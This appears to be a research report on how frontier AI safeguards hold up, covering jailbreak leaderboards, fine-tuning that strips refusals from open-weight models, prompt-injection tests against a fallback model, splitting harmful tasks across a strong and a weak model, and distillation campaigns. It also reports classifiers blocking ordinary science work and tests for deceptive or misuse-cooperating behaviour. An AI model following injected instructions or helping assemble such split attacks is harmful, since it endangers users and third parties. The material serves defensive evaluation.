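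The bound applies only to an attacker who searches the way FAR.AI did. The team left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's behaviour. These methods cost more to run, but the team acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. A skilled attacker might therefore find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 for less than $14,200.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support this caution. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that its experts had broken every system they tested. This took from about ten minutes for some kinds of harmful content to five hours for biological misuse. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies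 attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. A company therefore can't expect a more capable model to be harder to jailbreak unless it also invests in safeguards.

### What the leaderboard does not measure

FAR.AI tested models only in chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages. Attackers can also adapt over a long conversation or give a model tools and let it work as an agent. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks and found that success rates for the same model differed by up to 55 percentage points. Neither type of attack was always more successful, so a good result on single messages does not predict how well a model will resist attacks over a conversation.

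FAR.AI picked fields in which developers have worked hardest on safeguards, and reasoned that a company with weak protection there probably has weak protection elsewhere. Strong protection in these fields does not imply strong protection in others. For example, Fable 5 held up against requests about weapons and cyberattacks, but this is not evidence of how it handles requests for scams that involve no malware, which its cyber classifiers do not cover.

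Outside experts partly disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were, since similar questions come up in industry and teaching. This probably had little effect on the ranking, because when FAR.AI asked the four models to classify the requests, they either labelled them harmful or refused to classify them, with one exception from Grok 4.5.

A more important gap is that the graders did not check whether the answers were correct. A model may give a detailed answer that would fail in a laboratory, so the number of jailbreaks does not measure uplift.

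### Do newer versions have better safeguards?

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its biology safeguards without making similar progress in the other fields.

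A security index from F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products, also showed a decline. Grok 4.3 scored 70.28 and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, the lowest on the August 2026 list, while Fable 5 scored 98.01. The decline may have been temporary, as a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, gives Grok 4.7 a score of 93.31. F5's method differs from FAR.AI's, so the higher score suggests improvement but doesn't prove that the universal jailbreaks are gone.

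The leaderboard cannot show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards improved between versions, because neither the older models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) nor the newer ones had any universal jailbreaks.

The leaderboard comparison dates from July, and all four companies have since released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of these newer models but uses a different measure, the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards.

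| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

By this measure, Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as easy to break as GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry and twice as easy in biology. This gap isn't directly comparable with the one in July, which looks much larger, because one test looked at single successful attempts and the other at universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's cost estimates also depend on what each company charges for its model. Differences across the wider market remain large. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November with 24 models, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

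Protections can also change without a new release, because a company can adjust its classifiers at any time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of the same models with the same biology prompts. Most results stayed flat through October, but in early November one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Leaderboard results are therefore best read with their dates.

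### Why open-weight models have the least protection

All the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard run on their developers' servers. People who download an open-weight model run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies already downloaded.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally without classifiers, since a determined attacker would use them that way.

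Refusal training comes with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. Fine-tuning can make the model comply with requests it used to refuse. It does not need to add knowledge about weapons or hacking, because refusal training leaves much of that knowledge in place.

Some researchers have also tried to remove the dangerous knowledge, using methods known as unlearning. Bengio and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effects of these methods. Filtering harmful material out of the data before training appears to be more robust, but the datasets are so large that developers can't be sure they have found all of it. Filtering also suits some fields better than others. A developer might leave out material on pathogens at little commercial cost, but attackers also need programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people use these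 models.

Much of a closed model's protection can lie outside its weights. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when tested with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so a user of the hosted service would not have noticed the weakness, but someone with a copy of the early weights could have exploited it.

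Open-weight models also differ in how much refusal training they start with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. By contrast, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. Some of the tasks that GLM-5.2 accepted may have legitimate uses, so the comparison does not prove that its developer did less refusal training. The Kimi result shows that a high refusal rate on direct requests is a poor guide to how an open-weight model responds to an attacker. Davies estimated that open-weight systems were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

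### How far behind are open-weight models?

Weak safeguards matter more when a model is capable enough to help with serious harm. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated on its tracking page, *Open-weight models*, that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag for general capabilities, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3.

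The two figures probably differ mainly because they measure different skills. Epoch AI looked at hacking, while Raschka used general benchmark scores. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, much closer to Raschka's result. The lag also depends on the model. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the best open-weight model at the time, but Amazon's Ergo, released the same week, was 177 days behind.

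AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range, so it does not suggest that the gap kept closing over the summer, although the two organisations used different tests. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

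Open-weight models can already do serious offensive work despite being months behind. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

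## What happens when a blocked request goes to a weaker model?

When Claude Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Opus model usually answers it instead. Anthropic's tests suggest that this fallback works well against people who want dangerous help, but less well when an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In the tests where such attacks succeeded most often, they succeeded only against the Opus model that had taken over.

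### From the classifier to the answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company screens cyber requests. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic, and anything it flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a classifier. The system uses the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful cyber conversations it had collected and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

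The subject of a blocked request determines which model answers it instead. For Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cyber requests. In Anthropic's tests, the newer Opus 5 answered blocked requests about biology or AI research and development. Anthropic originally used a different kind of safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models, but later replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model, according to the changelog in *claude fable 5*, the earlier model's system card.

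The result also depends on how the user reaches Fable. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of the June version, explains that Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on fallback. Anthropic tells app users about the switch, but Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. The switch can also happen in the middle of a task, and the Opus model then continues with whatever access the user gave the agent.

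### Why Anthropic doesn't simply refuse

A mistaken block does less harm to the user when a fallback model answers the request. The best measurement comes from Vals AI, which runs public and private benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When Vals AI counted every block as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered blocked questions that made up about 38% of the test. If Anthropic had refused all blocked requests, users with ordinary science questions would have missed out on many correct answers.

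The other reason is that the older model is less dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable passes to it. This is too strong as a general statement, since Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, which Anthropic would have little need for if the model could do no harm.

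The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion depends on the classifiers firing, so it does not cover an attacker who gets past them.

The difference in ability is large. In one test, Anthropic gave models a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to build working attacks. Mythos 5.1, without safeguards, succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Opus 5 succeeded in 131, which may be why Anthropic sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8 instead of the newer model.

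In ordinary use, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback when Fable launched. Benchmarks trigger fallbacks more often because they contain more science and difficult technical work. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests, mostly on science questions. The rate was 100% on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. This task is harmless, but it resembles how attackers analyze compiled software.

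### Tests of prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that an agent will follow them. For instance, an email might carry hidden instructions to forward the past month's messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instructions and may follow them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and hijack every agent that follows the instructions.

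Prompt injection is a different risk from the one Fable's cyber and biology classifiers address. Those classifiers are meant to block misuse by the user, such as a request for malware, where the victims are other people. In a prompt injection attack, the user is the victim and has usually asked for something harmless.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for prompt injection with the cyber and biology classifiers and their fallbacks switched on, as they are in its products. The table gives the results without the additional probes Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions.

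| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Share of requests that an Opus model answered | Successes against Opus | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | 0.1% | 23% | 1 in 1,653 runs | 4 in 5,471 runs |
| Automated attacker, coding | 9.26% | 95% | 9.77% of its answers | 0 in 369 answers |
| Stronger automated attacker, coding | 56.87% | About 64% | All successes | 0 in 2,826 answers |
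| Automated attacker, computer use | 0.07% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 16% | 21 | 8 |

The fixed set contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions that Gray Swan organised. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked against several models and would cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or making an unwanted payment. Fallback made no visible difference on this set. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs went to Opus 4.8, which resisted the attacks as well as Fable did.

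Gray Swan's automated coding attacker is a harder test because it learns. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The stronger version of the attacker, trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks, succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of those that Fable 5.1 answered.

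The computer-use test covers agents that operate a graphical interface, and only two of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. For browser use, Anthropic built 110 environments with attacks it had first developed against Opus 4.7. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) drew attention to the role of fallback the day after the release, but mistakenly described the 29 successful browser attacks as computer use.

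### How vulnerable is the fallback model?

The two coding tests do not compare the models on equal terms, because the classifiers determined which requests each model answered. Results on the fixed set suggest how much this can matter. Attacks succeeded against 1.13% of the fallback answers in the test of Fable 5, but only 0.06% in the test of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 probably gave most of those answers in both tests, so much of the difference may come from which requests reached it.

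The attacks may also have suited Opus 4.8 unusually well. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, the version before 4.8. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might find more weaknesses in it.

Even so, the gap in the coding tests is too large to dismiss. The earlier attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that passed no requests to Opus. Against Fable 5.1 with fallback, it succeeded in 9.26%, about 30 times the rate. Anthropic attributes the difference almost entirely to the fallback.

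In the browser test, the weakness seems to lie in Opus 4.8 rather than in the switch itself. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successes, so about one in six attacks on it worked. Opus 5 took over in 5% of attempts, and one attack on it succeeded, a rate of about 2%. The rate for Fable 5.1 was slightly below 1%. The numbers for Opus 5 are small, but they suggest that a developer could keep fallback and lose less protection by choosing a more robust model, though for cyber requests that would mean giving blocked users a model that is better at hacking.

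Anthropic's additional safeguards close part of the gap. Its prompt injection probes inspect the results of an agent's actions, such as the content of a web page, before the model acts on them. The probes reduced the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest rate for any Claude model in that test, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Fable 5 failed once under the same protections, after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

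Anthropic considers the coding tests much harsher than real conditions. A real attacker does not usually know the exact task an agent is doing and risks detection with every attempt. This is a good reason not to read 56.87% as a forecast, but it doesn't explain the difference between the models, because both faced the same attacker.

### Fallback and misaligned behaviour

Fallback also affected a broader test of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had measured a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It expected Fable 5's alignment to be similar to Mythos 5's because the two share a model.

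Anthropic tested the complete 5.1 systems with an automated investigator, which put each one through about 720 scenarios and looked for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Fable 5.1 with fallback scored slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 because the Opus models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

Mythos 5.1 ran without cyber classifiers, and the conversation stopped when one of its remaining classifiers triggered. With Fable, the conversation continued on an Opus model, which then had further chances to behave badly. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the conversation continuing, rather than from which model answered. Mythos did worse on one measure, help with forbidden hacking, and Anthropic attributed this to the missing cyber classifiers.

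### Where the case for fallback holds

paddo criticised an arrangement in which the riskiest-looking requests go to the least robust model, but also gave a fair reply. The attack tests contain adversarial cyber tasks, and Anthropic wants its classifiers to fire on those. This explains why 64% or 95% of requests fell back in the coding tests when fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions did. Most people who use Fable will rarely be talking to Opus 4.8.

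The reply is less convincing about what should happen after a block. Anthropic's results do not separate blocks caused by the user's task from blocks caused by the injected text. If a harmless user task triggered the classifier, the block was a false positive, and the user lost the more robust model. If the injected text triggered it, the block was correct, but the system then passed the same text to a model that was more likely to follow it.

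Anthropic defends sending blocked requests to a weaker model by arguing that the weaker model can do less damage. This is persuasive for misuse, because someone who asks Fable for attack code receives at most what Opus 4.8 would have written, and anyone can ask Opus 4.8 directly. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its alignment test. It argues that at scores as low as Fable's, a category such as cooperation with misuse mostly measures whether a model is willing to help a little, and is less informative about how much harm the help could do. The defence is weaker when an attacker combines two models, as testers from Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1 and a less capable model.

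Switching to a weaker model mostly fails as a defence against prompt injection. Forwarding someone's email or deleting a folder takes little skill, so a less capable model can do it as well as a more capable one. The damage depends mainly on what the user has let the agent access, which stays the same when Opus takes over. Anthropic checked by hand the 29 cases in which browser attacks succeeded and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. But that result reflects which scenarios Anthropic built, not a limit on what a hijacked Opus model could do.

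An organisation that worries more about hijacking than about interruptions could use the API without fallback, so that a blocked task stops. According to the article, Anthropic's apps switched models automatically with Fable 5, so people using them had no such choice. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem and is working on how its different classifiers affect one another.

### The benchmark gap between Fable and Mythos

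The safeguards also reduce Fable's performance on work unrelated to attacks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic explained that the gap "reflects the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the June release, Anthropic had already warned that its precautions were imperfect and could wrongly hinder performance.

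The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so a 5.1-point difference is only about twice what chance would typically produce. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closer together, at 42% and 45%. The footnote also refers to earlier safeguards, so users of the finished product may lose less than the benchmark implies.

It is also unclear how much of the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench comes from weaker answers. paddo assumes that Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks and did them worse. But on two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable a score of zero wherever the safeguards intervened. If it did the same on Terminal-Bench, the gap shows the effect of blocking tasks outright, and users whose requests fell back to Opus would have seen a smaller drop in performance.

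### What outside evaluators could measure

Fallback made it hard for outsiders to tell which model they were testing. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, ran Fable 5 through Claude Code and found that it refused about 35% of the tasks and that some tasks switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch wasn't visible in the answers, so the evaluators had to search the logs to separate the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus contributed, which is closer to the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 achieved on its own.

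Evaluators treated the fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis counted the Opus answers toward Fable's score of 64.9 on its index, the highest at the time. Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback and another that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the GPQA Diamond score collapsed. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a large effect on users in one field.

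The right method depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Scores that include fallback answers show what an app user receives, while scores from Fable's own answers are better evidence of what the underlying model can do. However, leaving out the blocked tasks also changes the test, because the classifiers remove some subjects almost entirely. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

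Outsiders could not solve the problem by testing Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Anthropic has since restricted outside testing further by requiring external evaluations of Fable 5.1 to run with the blocking classifiers on, as a security measure. Its published figures for Fable 5.1's cyber abilities come from its own tests of Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

Ordinary users had a similar difficulty when Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, and many complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, it took an outside benchmark, BridgeBench, about a day to show that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

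Anthropic's monitoring created a separate obstacle, because all Fable 5 users had to let the company keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation under this condition because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

### Fallback in Fable 5.2

The November release is again one model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the new system card. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cyber requests.

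Blocks are less frequent with 5.2 than with 5.1, so fewer sessions should end up with Opus 4.8, and hijackers should encounter the weaker model less often. Opus 4.8 is no harder to hijack in the sessions that do reach it. The percentages from the 5.1 tests should not be applied to 5.2, since both the model and the rate of blocking have changed.

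## How can a weaker model help someone misuse a stronger one?

An attacker can combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that accepts them, and do harm that they couldn't do with either model alone. The attacker gives the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, and the weak model the easy but harmful part. The capable model's safeguards can work as intended and still fail to prevent this, because nobody asks that model for anything harmful. An attacker can also train the weak model on the capable model's answers and then use it without the capable model.

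### Splitting a task between two models

Developers usually test their models one at a time. A company may judge its best model safe to release because it refuses to help with an attack, and a smaller model with weaker refusals safe because it lacks the skill to carry one out. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024; final version at the machine learning conference ICML, 2025), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued that this reasoning fails because an attacker can use both models.

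At each turn, the attacker in this study looks at the task and all the answers so far, then chooses a model and writes a prompt for it. The attacker wins by obtaining an output that meets a fixed condition, such as a working malicious program, and loses after a set number of failed attempts. With only one model, this is ordinary misuse. Extra models help when their strengths differ, as they did in this study, where one model was more capable and the other was more likely to comply with harmful requests.

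The study leaves out people who could do the harmful work themselves, because they could have any model copy out the finished product, which would show nothing about the models. Combining a weaker model with a stronger one matters for attackers who want to automate the work, and so must set a plan in advance, or who want something that people can't produce without help. The experiments mostly concern automation.

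Jones and colleagues tried two kinds of decomposition, or splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. In manual decomposition, a person identifies how to split the task. The strong model produces a difficult but harmless version of what the attacker wants, and the weak model alters it. Automated decomposition is for tasks with no obvious split. The weak model proposes related harmless problems, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples for the real task.

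### What the pairs achieved

The researchers tested manual decomposition on code with a planted security flaw (300 cases) and on images containing nudity (300 cases). They tested automated decomposition on hacking scripts (130 cases) and on tweets meant to turn particular readers against a politician.

They also ran each model alone, once with a single prompt and once with the task split into parts that the same model solved. The split version is a control that separates the benefit of a second model from the benefit of splitting the task. The table gives the better of the two results for each model alone.

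| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 13B | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
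| Explicit images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Explicit images, yoga | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 12% | 1% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

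When used alone, the models failed for different reasons. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet refused at least 96% of the hacking requests. The two Mistral models responded 99% of the time, but their scripts seldom worked.

Splitting a task sometimes helped even without a second model. Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable of the three Claude models, went from 3.8% to 10.8% on hacking scripts when it solved the related problems itself. It reached 13.1% when Opus solved them, but the difference between 10.8% and 13.1% could easily be chance.

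The tweet experiment is the weakest evidence because GPT-4 simulated the readers, and nobody knows whether real people would have reacted the same way. The simulated readers' tweet histories came from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus did better together than either did alone, especially when the same tweets had to sway two simulated readers at once.

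GPT-4 also graded the code and the scripts. Some of the authors struggled to judge the code without help from a language model, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. A few wrong grades couldn't explain a jump from 3% to 43%, though. The image results avoid this problem because the authors graded the images by hand, in shuffled order, without knowing which method produced each one.

Claude 3 dates from early 2024 and Llama 2 from 2023, so these models are several generations older than Claude Fable. Jones and colleagues expected pairs to become more dangerous as both partners improved, but their results are mixed. Llama 2 70B did far better than the smaller Llama 2 models, but Mistral 7B beat the larger Mixtral with every strong partner on the planted-flaw task. Replacing Haiku with Opus raised Llama 2 70B's success rate only from 39.0% to 42.7%, which is within the margin of error.

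A more capable weak model also has less to gain from a partner. On the same task, Opus raised the success rate by 39 percentage points for Llama 2 70B but only 6 for Mixtral, which could already do a quarter of the tasks alone. Mixtral did no better with Haiku than alone. The open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so they could make better use of a strong model's answers but need them for fewer tasks.

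### Why a check on single requests misses this

Suppose a school gives its pupils a capable AI tutor that will explain anything but won't write homework for them to hand in. A pupil wants a finished essay on the causes of the French Revolution, which takes ten steps. The tutor helps with nine of them, such as listing the main causes, explaining the state's debts, comparing what historians think and suggesting an outline. It refuses the tenth, which is to turn the notes into an essay in a teenager's voice. The pupil then gives the notes to a weak free chatbot, which could not have worked out the history but can easily write it up.

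The tutor's safeguard made no mistake. Each of the nine requests was ordinary schoolwork, and a pupil honestly revising might have sent them all. The only successful request that broke the rule went to a different company's model.

Making the safeguard stricter would mostly block honest pupils. If it wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it stops at least one of the cheat's nine requests is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. For an even chance, it would have to block more than 7% of everyone's ordinary requests. Even then, the cheat could rephrase the blocked question or look up the missing part.

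Looking at all nine requests together would help if the sequence were unusual, so researchers have begun to build tests, such as Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, for safeguards that track requests over time. In this example, though, the full history looks like a pupil studying for an exam. The tutor's developer would need to see the tenth request to know otherwise, but that request went to the chatbot, whose developer would see only a request to write up some notes.

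### The Trajectory Labs exercise

Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that red-teamed Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw, inside an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic, the testers found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploits from Fable alone, but they got four when they also used a less capable model.

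Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and discounted one in which Fable had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the work into requests that the policy also permits. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the second model supplied the decisive attack steps and Fable mostly contributed general, defensive or educational material, though in one session Fable also wrote some of the components.

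The ten sessions are the ones the testers thought worth reporting, out of many hours of attempts, so four out of ten is not a success rate. It is more informative that Fable's safeguards blocked the requests that stated the objective, and that the exploits came from work in which Fable was given neither the target nor the overall aim.

The other outside tests in the system card examined Fable by itself and found very little that would help an attacker. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploit in 24 scenarios, each built around a known flaw, and got useful information from only two of 200 questions. Jones and colleagues warned against relying on single-model tests for the kind of conclusion these results suggest, that Fable gives attackers almost nothing.

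Anthropic played down the four exploits. Each approach worked only for its own task and took a lot of manual work, and the company expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, the testers gained nothing by using Fable. The expectation is reasonable for well-known flaws, since a weaker model may have learned about them from public write-ups. But the system card gives no results for the second model working alone. Jones and colleagues made that comparison for every pair of models they tested. A strong partner made no difference to one weak model and raised another's success rate about thirteenfold, so it is hard to predict how much Fable helped without testing the second model alone.

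Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, may behave differently. But a better classifier would not necessarily change the result, because Anthropic's policy allowed the individual requests. To prevent this kind of misuse by screening single requests, the company would have to start refusing defensive and educational work.

### When splitting fails

Some tasks do not divide into a hard, harmless part and an easy, harmful one. Planting a flaw in a program does divide this way, because writing the program is most of the work. Hacking scripts don't divide as obviously, and the best pair of models in the 2024 study succeeded on only about a fifth of them. If an attacker wants an exploit for a flaw that nobody has written about, writing the exploit may be the hard part, and a weak model could not add it at the end. Trajectory Labs used documented flaws, so its exercise doesn't show how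 well a pair would do on undocumented ones.

The weak model, or the person using it, must also recognise a good answer. This is fairly easy with a short program, which can be tested by running it. In chemistry, a detailed and fluent answer can contain an error that ruins the whole procedure, and an attacker who could reliably spot that error would need less help.

The weak model also needs skill to join the parts. For the planted-flaw task, Llama 2 13B only had to alter complete code from Claude 3 Opus, but it succeeded just 4% of the time. Success is harder on longer tasks because the weak model has more chances to make a mistake. If a task requires nine answers and the model has a 90% chance of using each one correctly, it will use all nine correctly only 39% of the time. At 99% per answer, that rises to 91%. A modest improvement in the weak model can therefore turn a method that usually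 fails into one that usually works, which is a reason not to rely on the poor results of 2023 models as a guide to later ones.

The people at Trajectory Labs were professionals, and Anthropic said they still needed substantial manual iteration. A beginner probably wouldn't know how to divide the task, and an expert might not need the stronger model. Pairing the two models seems most useful to people who understand the task well enough to plan it but can't do every part, and to skilled attackers who want to work faster.

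### Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers

An attacker who splits tasks has to return to the strong model for each new task, which gives the developer another chance to notice. Distillation avoids this by training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. Once the weaker model has learned from enough of them, its owner can run it without the stronger model.

Distillation is a normal technique that AI companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it can also transfer abilities to a company that has no permission to copy them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over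 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. Anthropic did not accuse them of seeking help with weapons, so the connection to misuse is indirect. Anthropic worries that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that anyone could use the copied abilities if a company then published the copy's weights.

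Distillers copy a model's answers but not the classifiers and account checks around it, and they have little reason to keep its refusals. They can add their own refusal training, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refuses almost all direct harmful requests, but a simple bypass defeats those refusals.

Each request in a distillation campaign may look harmless. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is unremarkable on its own. The campaign becomes easy to recognise when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Large-scale distillation is therefore easier to detect than a single attacker splitting up a single task, as long as the developer can connect the accounts.

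In September, Anthropic described five campaigns to distill Claude, with nearly 200 million exchanges in total, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The total is about twelve times the February figure, but some of the increase may come from better detection.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory that month. They named six companies and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, which goes much further than saying that the campaigns took place. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges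 shows how much data a company collected, but not how much that data improved its model.

### Anthropic's defences against distillation

When Fable's distillation classifier sends a request to Opus 4.8, the distiller collects an older model's answers, which should make the resulting copy less capable. Anthropic also searches its 30 days of stored data for attacks that span many requests.

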